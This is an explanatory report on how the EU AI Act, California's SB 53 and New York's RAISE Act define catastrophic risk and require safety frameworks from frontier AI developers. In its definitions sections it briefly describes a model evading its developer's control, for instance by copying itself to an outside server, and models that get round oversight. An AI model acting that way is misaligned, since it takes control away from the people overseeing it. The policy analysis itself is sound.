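# How the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make catastrophic risk duties checkable

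## The three laws, the companies they cover, and what checking a duty involves

The European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) require developers of the most capable AI models to manage the risk that a model contributes to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a very large cyberattack. All three work mainly through documents. A developer writes down how it assesses and reduces the risk, applies those procedures to its models, and reports the results to a regulator, the public or both. None of the laws sets a numerical limit on a model's risk, so a regulator cannot check compliance by measuring a model against one. Whether a duty can be checked therefore depends largely on what evidence it produces and who can examine that evidence.

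### Why legislators single out frontier models

The models in question are foundation models, which are trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. The "frontier" consists of the most advanced foundation models at a given time. Their generality worries legislators because a model that can tutor a chemistry student may also be able to help someone make a nerve agent, and its developer cannot list in advance everything it can do.

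California's legislature gave its reasons for SB 53 in the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws. Legislators were concerned about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, where a model acts outside its operators' control. They noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. They also wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier from the law's duties, but acknowledged that those companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too and need further legislation.

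All three laws set their thresholds by the computation used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations. Computation is a stand-in for capability, which nobody can measure before the model exists. A developer can estimate the computation beforehand. A common rule of thumb for many models is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, then multiply by six. By this rule, a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 5 x 10^25 operations.

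### How the laws came into force

The AI Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. Since 2 August 2025, companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market have owed duties under it. The heaviest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the EU's legal category for the most capable models. Systemic risk means large-scale harm arising from what such models can do. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later, on 2 August 2026, and does so through its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A developer can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter (from here on, "the Code") deals with systemic risk.

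The American state approach began with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it sorted models by size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose recommendations the legislature cites in SB 53. The new bill dropped the general duty of care and focused on disclosure. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

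Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and then signed a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. She had made the first signature conditional on lawmakers agreeing to changes, most of which brought the act into line with California's, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by the day the act takes effect, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law.

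### Which companies the laws cover

The EU AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, on grounds such as how many businesses use it.

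The state laws define a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and allow no such argument in either direction. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a training run in which it intends to use that much computation. Both states define a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but only the large ones must write a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A start-up with billions in investment but little revenue would not have these additional duties.

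A model trained with 5 x 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk under the EU AI Act, because that is five times the Act's threshold. It is not a frontier model under the California and New York laws, whose threshold is twice as high as the model's total. Later training can push it over the state threshold, because both state laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that adjusts a finished model) along with the original run.

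| Hypothetical model | Developer's revenue | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 x 10^25 operations | $2 billion | Presumed systemic risk | Outside both laws |
| The same model after a further 6 x 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning | $2 billion | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier model, large frontier developer |
| 2 x 10^26 operations | $200 million | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier model, but no duty to write a framework |

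It is less clear whether a company is covered when it fine-tunes another company's model. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", which suggests that lightly fine-tuning someone else's frontier model would not make a company a frontier developer. The law firm Cooley nevertheless advises companies that fine-tune or retrain such models to check whether New York's law covers them. The original RAISE Act also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The March amendment removed that provision, so a highly capable distilled model can now fall below the threshold.

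The laws also differ in geographic reach. The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. New York's law covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", and exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research. SB 53 contains no territorial clause. California courts generally presume that state law stops at the state border, so a developer based elsewhere might argue that SB 53 does not apply to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could make little use of that argument because they all have their headquarters in California.

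Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company falls under these laws. Revenue appears in audited accounts, at least for listed companies, but the operations count is in the developer's own records. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027, and to aim for ones that parties other than the developer can verify. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

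### Four ways to check a duty

Suppose a town requires every restaurant to write a hygiene plan and follow it. An inspector can start by asking to see the plan, which settles whether it exists. If the plan says a cook will record the refrigerator's temperature every morning, the inspector can look for missing days in the log to check conformity, which means whether the restaurant does what it wrote. The entries may still be false, so the inspector tests their accuracy by putting a thermometer in the refrigerator and comparing its readings with the log. But a restaurant with a complete and accurate log can still poison its customers if the plan allows the refrigerator to run at 15°C. The plan is adequate only if following it faithfully keeps the danger acceptably low.

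The labels existence, conformity, accuracy and adequacy are useful because each check requires something different. Anyone with a web browser can check existence by confirming that a company has published a document. Checking conformity requires access to internal records or to employees willing to talk. Checking accuracy requires a measurement that the company does not control. Judging adequacy requires reliable facts and a standard to compare them with. The labels are not legal terms, and none of the three statutes sorts its duties this way.

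A single duty can call for several of these checks. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its safety framework. The public can check existence by seeing whether the framework is published, but checking conformity means checking implementation and compliance, which happen inside the company. Another clause forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which bears on accuracy, though it excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to deploy a model, but the developer does this review itself, and SB 53 sets no standard for passing it.

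The version of New York's RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 had a stricter rule, which prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A regulator or court applying that rule would have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable, and so to judge adequacy directly. The March amendment removed the ban before it took effect.

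That judgement would have been difficult. The restaurant inspector can say that 15 degrees is too warm because microbiologists have measured how quickly bacteria grow at each temperature and health agencies have counted outbreaks for decades. No such record exists for catastrophes caused with the help of AI, and a few years without one are very weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose that frontier models have been in use for n years without a catastrophe, and that the yearly probability of one, r, is constant. The highest r that still leaves a 5% chance of n years without a catastrophe satisfies (1 - r)^n = 0.05. For four years, r is about 53%, so four years without a catastrophe cannot rule out, at the usual 95% level of confidence, that one is more likely than not in any given year. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

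Counting each model's time in use separately would shorten the wait only if old models resembled new ones. But developers release new models largely because the new ones can do more. Attackers also learn, so a safeguard that held last year may fail this year, even on the same model.

The remaining evidence is indirect and consists of tests of what a model can do, attempts to break its safeguards, and experts' estimates of how much the results matter. A test can show, for instance, that a model gives a novice little help with one step of making a weapon. Estimating the probability of an attack from that result requires assumptions about who would try, what else they would need and whether anyone would stop them. Reasonable experts can disagree about each assumption, and the developer is the first to choose which ones to use.

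### The state laws in court and in Congress

Both state laws depend on requiring companies to publish information, and companies can challenge that requirement as compelled speech under the First Amendment. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now SpaceXAI, has challenged another California law, AB 2013, on this ground. That law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. On 5 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it, according to AI Law Wiki's *News xAI v Bonta California AI Transparency Ruling 2026*. By late July the dispute was before a federal appeals court. Swift (2026) reported for the legal news service MLex that it was the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to get that far. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that an appeals ruling could undo other disclosure laws. SB 53 and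 the RAISE Act could plausibly be among them, since LawAI, a legal research institute, includes both in its discussion of AI transparency measures and First Amendment scrutiny.

Federal pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law, is a separate threat, but as of early December 2026 Congress had passed no statute that would displace either act. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court. The Department of Justice set up a unit to do this in a memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), which gives as possible grounds that such laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations. In April the department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law, as reported in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), and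 Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act appears to have drawn a similar federal suit. The department now plans to fold the unit into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*. In Congress, a bipartisan House draft covered in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. The leading bill at the end of November was the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would bar "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of what the two state laws cover. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or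 Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the bill is being rewritten as Democrats prepare to take over the House in January. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, but her proposal did not settle who would decide which laws are more protective.

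## How each law defines the risk to be managed

The California and New York laws cover only very large harms from a single incident in which a model behaves in one of three ways. The EU AI Act describes its risk in much broader and vaguer terms, and the Code adds four specific risks that every signatory has to assess. These definitions deal with how large a harm would be or how widely it would spread, but none sets a probability of harm above which a developer has to hold a model back.

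### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

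- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's amended act copies this definition almost word for word (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

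Investigators could establish some of these elements as facts after a disaster. If someone followed a model's instructions to make a nerve agent and released it on an underground train, hospitals could count the casualties and investigators could check the developer's logs to see what the model had written. Other elements would still be matters of judgement. But the developer has to apply the definition before any disaster, when even the number of casualties is a forecast.

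Neither statute defines "foreseeable" or "material". In negligence law, a foreseeable harm is roughly one that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated, so a developer probably could not excuse itself by saying it had not thought of a danger. "Material" is less clear. It could mean that the probability is more than negligible, or that the risk is important enough to affect a decision. American securities law uses the second meaning and weighs the probability of an uncertain event against its size. If a court did the same here, a very small chance of killing a million people could be material even if the same chance of killing 51 was not.

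"Materially contribute" is a test of causation. The model need not be the main cause of the disaster, but it has to make a real difference. In the nerve agent case, that means comparing what the attacker did with what the same person would have managed without the model, and nobody can observe the latter. Tests that compare volunteers with and without access to a model can inform the comparison, but someone still has to decide how large a difference is material.

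The casualty threshold is an exact number, so a disaster that kills exactly 50 people falls just short. But neither act defines "serious injury", so lawyers could dispute the total even if doctors had described each injury. Property includes intangible property, which plausibly covers stolen cryptocurrency, but both acts exclude falls in the value of shares. It is unclear whether lost income counts. For example, a cyberattack that closed a large port for a month might cost traders billions in missed sales while damaging very little property.

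The acts do not define "incident" either. If a model released a self-copying program that damaged 10,000 companies over several weeks, an attorney general might call it one incident and the developer's lawyers might call it 10,000. Insurance contracts raise the same problem. The World Trade Center's insurers spent years in court over whether the two-plane attack in September 2001 was one occurrence or two.

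The weapons category covers a person who uses the model as an adviser, but the category for cyberattacks and other crimes requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. The acts do not specify whose oversight counts. On a literal reading, a hacker who chooses the targets and approves each step is overseeing the model, so the attack falls outside that category however much damage it does. A court could decide that only oversight by someone trying to prevent harm is meaningful, but the text does not require that reading. The gap matters because criminals who use models as tools are at least as plausible a threat as a model that attacks by itself.

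The wording of each category also calls for judgement. A developer can test how well a model answers questions about weapons, but "expert-level" doesn't specify which expert to compare it with or on which part of the work. Murder and theft depend partly on intent, so a court would have to imagine a human doing what the model did and infer that person's intentions. Evading control need not involve a weapon or a crime. If a model copied itself to an outside server and did nothing further, it would have evaded control, and the developer would have to judge whether that could foreseeably lead to a disaster.

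Three exclusions narrow the definition further. The first covers risk from information that is available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can cite a chemistry textbook to claim this exclusion, but not another developer's model. The exclusion is easy to check when a model repeats a published passage, but harder when it collects scattered facts into a plan or works out why a reaction failed. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, which leaves a court to decide what is lawful. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute, which adds little to the causation test.

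Unless a court or regulator settles these questions, each developer answers them for itself. An office in New York's Department of Financial Services ("the DFS office") administers the RAISE Act and has broad power to make rules under it. From 2028, the office must also publish a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends to the act. SB 53 gives no California agency similar rulemaking power, as Cooley points out. California's yearly review of definitions covers which models and companies are subject to the law, but not the meaning of catastrophic risk.

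SB 53's whistleblower protections repeat the definition of catastrophic risk but apply it to all foundation models, not only frontier models. An employee can therefore report a catastrophic risk from one of a frontier developer's smaller models, even though the developer's safety framework does not have to cover that model.

### New York's earlier definition of critical harm

New York started with a different definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025, covered "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in lost money or property. A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to cause or materially enable the harm. The harm also had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from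 a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

California's wording is stricter on developers in some respects. It lowered the casualty threshold, so an incident that seriously injures between 51 and 99 people can now count. It also made evasion of control a separate category, which applies even if the model does nothing resembling a crime.

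It also removed a test that would have made it harder to attribute misuse to a developer. Under the original act, harm inflicted by another person, such as a terrorist, counted as a result of the developer's activities only if three conditions held: the activities were a substantial factor in the harm; the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of the activities; and a different design, better security or other safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes New York's original standard as narrower than California's, citing the "probable consequence" requirement.

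That description fits misuse, but the original act was broader in other ways. Critical harm did not have to arise from a single incident. The act covered conduct that would amount to any crime in New York's penal law requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or to soliciting or aiding such a crime. This would have included arson and manslaughter, which are not on California's list. The weapons category did not require expert-level help, and the act had no exclusion for information that was already public.

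The amendment also removed the ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban had made the probability of critical harm matter under the law. The act's definition now describes a risk instead of a harm, but no rule in the act limits how high this catastrophic risk may be.

### Systemic risk in the EU

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the AI Act's list of definitions, defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build products on a model and the people who use those products.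 The definition doesn't specify a number of casualties or a sum of money.

A regulator can establish some facts, such as how many businesses use a model or how it scores on a test, but it takes judgement to decide whether an impact is "significant" or a risk is "specific" to advanced capabilities. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A risk that was specific to the best models in 2024 may now be common to hundreds of cheaper ones.

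The Act also uses "systemic risk" as a label for models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which technical evaluation can show even when the model is below the computation threshold. When the Commission designates a model by its own decision, it applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, test results, the tools available to the model and the number of users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market.

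These criteria determine which models carry the heavier duties, and the label applies without anyone having to show that a particular model is dangerous. The European Commission's *Recital 111* gives the legislators' reasoning that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. It also anticipates that the computation threshold will need adjusting as algorithms and hardware improve. California and New York treat a model's classification and its risk separately, so a company can have a frontier model and conclude that it poses no catastrophic risk.

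The EU AI Act's recitals explain the law's purpose but impose no duties by themselves. Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, help with biological weapons, disinformation, discrimination, models that copy themselves, and an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city.

This broad definition has drawn criticism. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that systemic risk in the AI Act is more a stand-in for uncertainty about what the models will do than a concrete threshold, and that the Act leaves private companies to decide much of what it means. The term comes from finance, where it means the risk that one institution's failure will spread to others. Financial regulators can study well-documented cases such as the 2008 crisis, but Carey regards the systemic risks of AI as speculative and diffuse by comparison.

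For developers that sign the Code, part of this uncertainty disappears. The experts who chaired its drafting, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, specify four risks that a signatory has to assess for every model in the category:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to acquire or much more destructive.
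- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct the model, change it or shut it down.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

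The Code's first three risks overlap with the kinds of conduct in the state laws but are broader. The Code sets no minimum number of casualties, so loss of control counts as a risk in its own right, whether or not 50 people would be harmed. Cyber offence includes lowering the barriers for human attackers, so it covers a hacker who directs a model step by step. Harmful manipulation has no counterpart in the state definition.

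Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks by listing candidates under five headings taken from the Act: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include damage to public mental health, loss of privacy, concentration of power and harm to the environment. In compiling the list, signatories have to consider what they know about the model and similar ones, past incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office.

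The developer then examines the nature and possible sources of each candidate risk. A risk counts as systemic only if it has the features in the Act's definition. The Code adds considerations that can strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic, such as how quickly the harm could happen, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a few people could cause it. Possible sources include what the model can do, how it tends to behave and which tools it can use. The developer then writes scenarios of how each remaining risk might come about.

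A developer might wonder whether its chatbot could harm people who become emotionally dependent on it. Public mental health is one of the Code's examples, and a chatbot with millions of users has wide reach. But weaker chatbots may do the same harm, so the developer might decide that the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities and exclude it. Where the Code is ambiguous, the developer must interpret the list of risks in good faith, considering how probable and severe the harm is. Carey's objection is therefore weaker for the four specified risks than for other risks. The AI Office can easily check whether a developer has assessed all four, but it has no complete list against which to check the others.

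### Three scenarios

To see how the definitions differ, suppose a developer whose model falls under all three laws foresees three possible results of releasing it. In the first, the model carries out thirty separate cyberattacks, each destroying $50 million worth of property, totalling $1.5 billion. In the second, a single attack seriously injures 60 people. In the third, a political group uses the model to manipulate millions of voters with personalised falsehoods, and nobody suffers physical harm.

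| Scenario | EU AI Act and Code | California and New York's amended act | New York's original act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty cyberattacks, $1.5 billion in total | Inside, as cyber offence | Outside, if each attack is a separate incident | Probably inside, if the model acts without meaningful human intervention |
| One attack, 60 serious injuries | Inside if it involves a specified risk; otherwise the developer decides | Inside if the model's conduct is of a listed kind | Outside, because fewer than 100 people are hurt |
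| Manipulation of voters | Inside, as harmful manipulation | Outside | Outside |

The cyberattacks show the effect of the single-incident rule. One attack that destroyed $1.1 billion worth of property would meet the state threshold, but thirty smaller ones, counted separately, would not, even though they would do more damage in total. A developer could not necessarily ignore the smaller attacks, because a series of them would be evidence that a much larger one was foreseeable. The attorney general might also argue that attacks launched by the same model through the same software flaw were one incident. New York's original act had no single-incident rule, and its wording did not prevent anyone from adding the losses together. The Code requires the developer to assess cyber offence even if each attack falls below a set sum, although the size of each attack affects how serious the risk is.

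Under the state laws, whether the risk of an attack that injures 60 people counts depends on the method. Releasing a nerve agent made with the model's expert-level help counts, but using an ordinary bomb built with equally good help does not, because conventional explosives are not on the list and the model did not act by itself. A cyberattack on a hospital network might or might not count, depending on how closely a human directed it. The Code covers the nerve agent and, if it is sophisticated and large enough, the cyberattack. The ordinary bomb is not one of the Code's four specified risks, so the developer would have to decide whether help with explosives amounts to a systemic risk to public security. The developer might reasonably conclude that older models and public manuals offer much the same help.

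The regimes differ most on the manipulation of voters. A campaign that changed the result of a national election would fall outside the state definition if it injured nobody and damaged no property. New York's original act had a broader list of crimes, but it would also have excluded such a campaign because it required casualties or financial damage. The EU treats democracy itself as something a model can harm. Its regulators can therefore consider a wider range of risks, but the limits are harder to define because all political campaigns try to change what voters believe. A developer has to decide when persuasion becomes "strategic distortion" without a measure comparable to a casualty count.

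### Size without probability

The state thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion measure how bad a disaster would be, but expected harm also depends on probability. Suppose a model had a 90% chance each year of causing an accident that seriously injures 40 people. It would injure an average of 36 people a year, but the risk would fall outside the definition. Another model might have a one in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone kill 10,000 people with a biological weapon. That averages one death a year, but the risk would fall inside the definition if it was material.

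One good reason to single out rare, enormous harms is that ordinary product liability law deals better with frequent accidents than with a disaster that could bankrupt the company responsible. If a risk falls within the definition, the developer has to address it, but the developer chooses its own thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities are dangerous. SB 53 itself would not forbid a company to release a model that it believed had a 1% yearly chance of killing thousands of people, provided that the company's framework allowed the release, the company followed the framework and it did not mislead anyone about the danger.

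The EU comes closer to setting a standard for probability. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and signatories of the Code must estimate both. But the estimate may be a verbal score such as "moderate", and the developer sets its own criteria for an acceptable result.

Aviation has a numerical standard for risk. Under American and European guidance for certifying large aircraft, a failure that would cause a crash is acceptable only if engineers expect it less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate that rate from the measured failure rates of individual parts. AI developers lack comparable measurements, so they could meet a similar limit only with an estimate based largely on their own assumptions.

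## The safety frameworks that developers write for themselves

None of the three laws sets an acceptable probability of catastrophe, so each developer sets its own limits in a safety framework, a document explaining how it will recognise a dangerous model and what it will do about one. The laws built on frameworks that developers had already adopted voluntarily. Anthropic first issued its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American developers promised world leaders that they would keep and follow such policies, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

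Most frameworks follow a similar procedure, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) outlines. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A developer identifies the main risks, sets "capability thresholds" for them, tests its models against the thresholds and adds safeguards when a model crosses one. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as finding unknown software flaws without human help. Developers use it instead of a probability of harm.

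### What California and New York require

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, SB 53's section on frameworks, requires a large frontier developer to describe how it "approaches" ten matters. The developer decides most of what the framework says about them.

| What the framework must cover | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| 1. Using national and international standards and industry best practices | Which ones to adopt |
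| 2. Setting and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Where each threshold lies and how to test for it |
| 3. Applying mitigations in response to the assessments | Which safeguards to use, and how strong they are |
| 4. Reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company | Who does the review and what counts as adequate |
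| 5. Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Whom to use, for which models and with how much access |
| 6. Updating the framework | What triggers an update, and how much a model must change before it needs a new public report |
| 7. Protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering | How much security is enough |
| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | How to detect them and who responds |
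| 9. Making sure staff carry out these processes | How to divide responsibility |
| 10. Managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including models that get round oversight | How closely to monitor that use |

A description of an approach can contain very little detail. A company that wrote "we decide case by case whether to involve outside evaluators" would arguably have covered the fifth matter. SB 53's definition of a framework is slightly more demanding. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a framework consists of "documented technical and organizational protocols", and a protocol is ordinarily a procedure that people can follow. A court might therefore reject a framework that only states good intentions. But the law doesn't set a minimum number of thresholds or specify any tests or safeguards.

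SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anyone who keeps copies of the old versions can check whether a company has explained a change, though SB 53 gives nobody the power to reject the explanation.

The 30 days allowed for publishing changes would let a developer loosen a rule on 1 March, release a model under the looser rule on 2 March and publish the new text on 31 March. Until then, outsiders would be comparing the release with the old rule. An attorney general could argue that the published version still bound the developer on 2 March, but SB 53 does not specify which version applies.

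New York's framework duty covers the same ten matters, with the same annual review and 30-day deadline. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says the framework must include how the developer "handles" each matter, whereas California's law uses "approaches". "Handles" could be more demanding, because a company can have an approach to incidents before it has built anything to detect them, but it is harder to claim to handle incidents without a working procedure. The difference may have little effect in practice, since the firm concludes that the two laws "mandate identical frontier AI frameworks". A developer that publishes one document for both states would be safest describing what its staff actually do.

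### What the Code requires

The EU Code is more specific about what a framework must contain. Under its first commitment, in the text by Samwald and colleagues, a signatory's framework must give a high-level description of how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk, both now and in its plans. It must also include:

- the points in a model's life at which the company will run quick additional tests, with reasons for choosing them;
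- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including "risk tiers", and the safeguards the company would need at each tier;
- estimates of when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, with the assumptions behind them;
- whether governments or other outsiders have any influence over decisions to develop or release a model, and by what process;
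- who in the company is responsible for what, and how the company updates the framework.

California has no equivalent of the forecast. A signatory might estimate that it will probably have a model in its top cyber tier within 9 to 15 months. The AI Office can later compare that estimate with what happened. A company whose models repeatedly reach a tier a year earlier than forecast has a poor understanding of its own progress, and the AI Office could ask whether its safeguards will be ready in time.

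Signatories must keep the framework "state-of-the-art". They must reassess it every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate or that they are not following it. A serious incident involving a similar model at another company can be such a reason. In each reassessment, the company considers whether its procedures suit the risks of its models, taking into account how it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months. It also records every instance in which it failed to follow the framework since the last assessment, with the reasons. If it finds a danger of further lapses, it must write a plan to prevent them. This record could be valuable evidence for a regulator, but the company compiles it, and the first commitment does not itself require the company to send it to the AI Office.

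A signatory must give the AI Office unredacted access to its framework within five business days of finalising the document or any update. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. The signatory must also finalise its framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, which normally gives the AI Office about a week to read it before release. Californians may see only a redacted version, because SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe and justify the omissions.

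### From a promise to a duty

Before 2026, a company that broke its own framework risked bad publicity. SB 53 now requires large developers to "comply with" the frameworks they publish, so one that ignores its own rules breaks California law and may have to pay a civil penalty. New York's act will have the same effect once it is in force. In the EU, a company that signs the Code and then departs from its framework weakens its main evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

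Suppose a framework contains the rule "An outside firm will test every new model's hacking ability for at least ten working days before release". Investigators could compare the firm's records with the release date. If the firm had only six working days, the developer would have broken the law, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

Suppose the framework also contains the rule "We will withhold any model that can shut down a national power grid without human help". The developer could release a model that can shut down every hospital in a city, but not the grid, and still comply with this part of the framework. SB 53 makes the company's threshold binding but doesn't require it to be low enough to cover such a model.

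The Code gives the AI Office a somewhat stronger basis for judging adequacy. "State-of-the-art" can be read as a comparison with other companies, so the AI Office could object that a signatory's threshold is far laxer than its competitors'. But the comparison will not reveal a problem if the whole industry sets its thresholds too high.

### What the frameworks of 2026 contain

Comparisons of frameworks have mostly recorded which elements they include. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found capability thresholds in nine and measures to secure model weights in eleven. These counts show that companies broadly agree on what a framework should look like, but they do not measure quality, because a policy with one lax threshold counts the same as a policy with ten strict ones. METR also found differences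 of substance, with xAI and the coding-model developer Magic relying heavily on numerical test scores while most others did not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as Gallagher summarises it, found that twelve companies had published or updated frameworks in 2025, but that it was still uncertain how well the frameworks worked and outsiders had done little to assess compliance.

OpenAI and Anthropic now each keep two frameworks, one to satisfy the law and one to set out their own policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the Code. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* remains company policy and sets out the safeguards that OpenAI expects to need for more capable models. OpenAI (2026) calls it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that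 go beyond the law.

For cyber offence, for example, the legal framework sorts models into three tiers, and the upper two closely resemble levels in the company's own policy.

| Tier in OpenAI's legal framework | What a model in the tier can do | Similar level in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give help equivalent to public sources, or technical help with known methods of attack | Below High |
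| 2 | Remove bottlenecks that limit small groups, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | High |
| 3 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Critical |

These tiers are reasonably concrete. An expert who watched a model break into a well-defended test network by itself could say it was probably beyond tier 1. But OpenAI makes the decision, which it describes as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The tests use scores that OpenAI chose in advance, and a high score indicates only that the model *may* have reached the next tier. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out.

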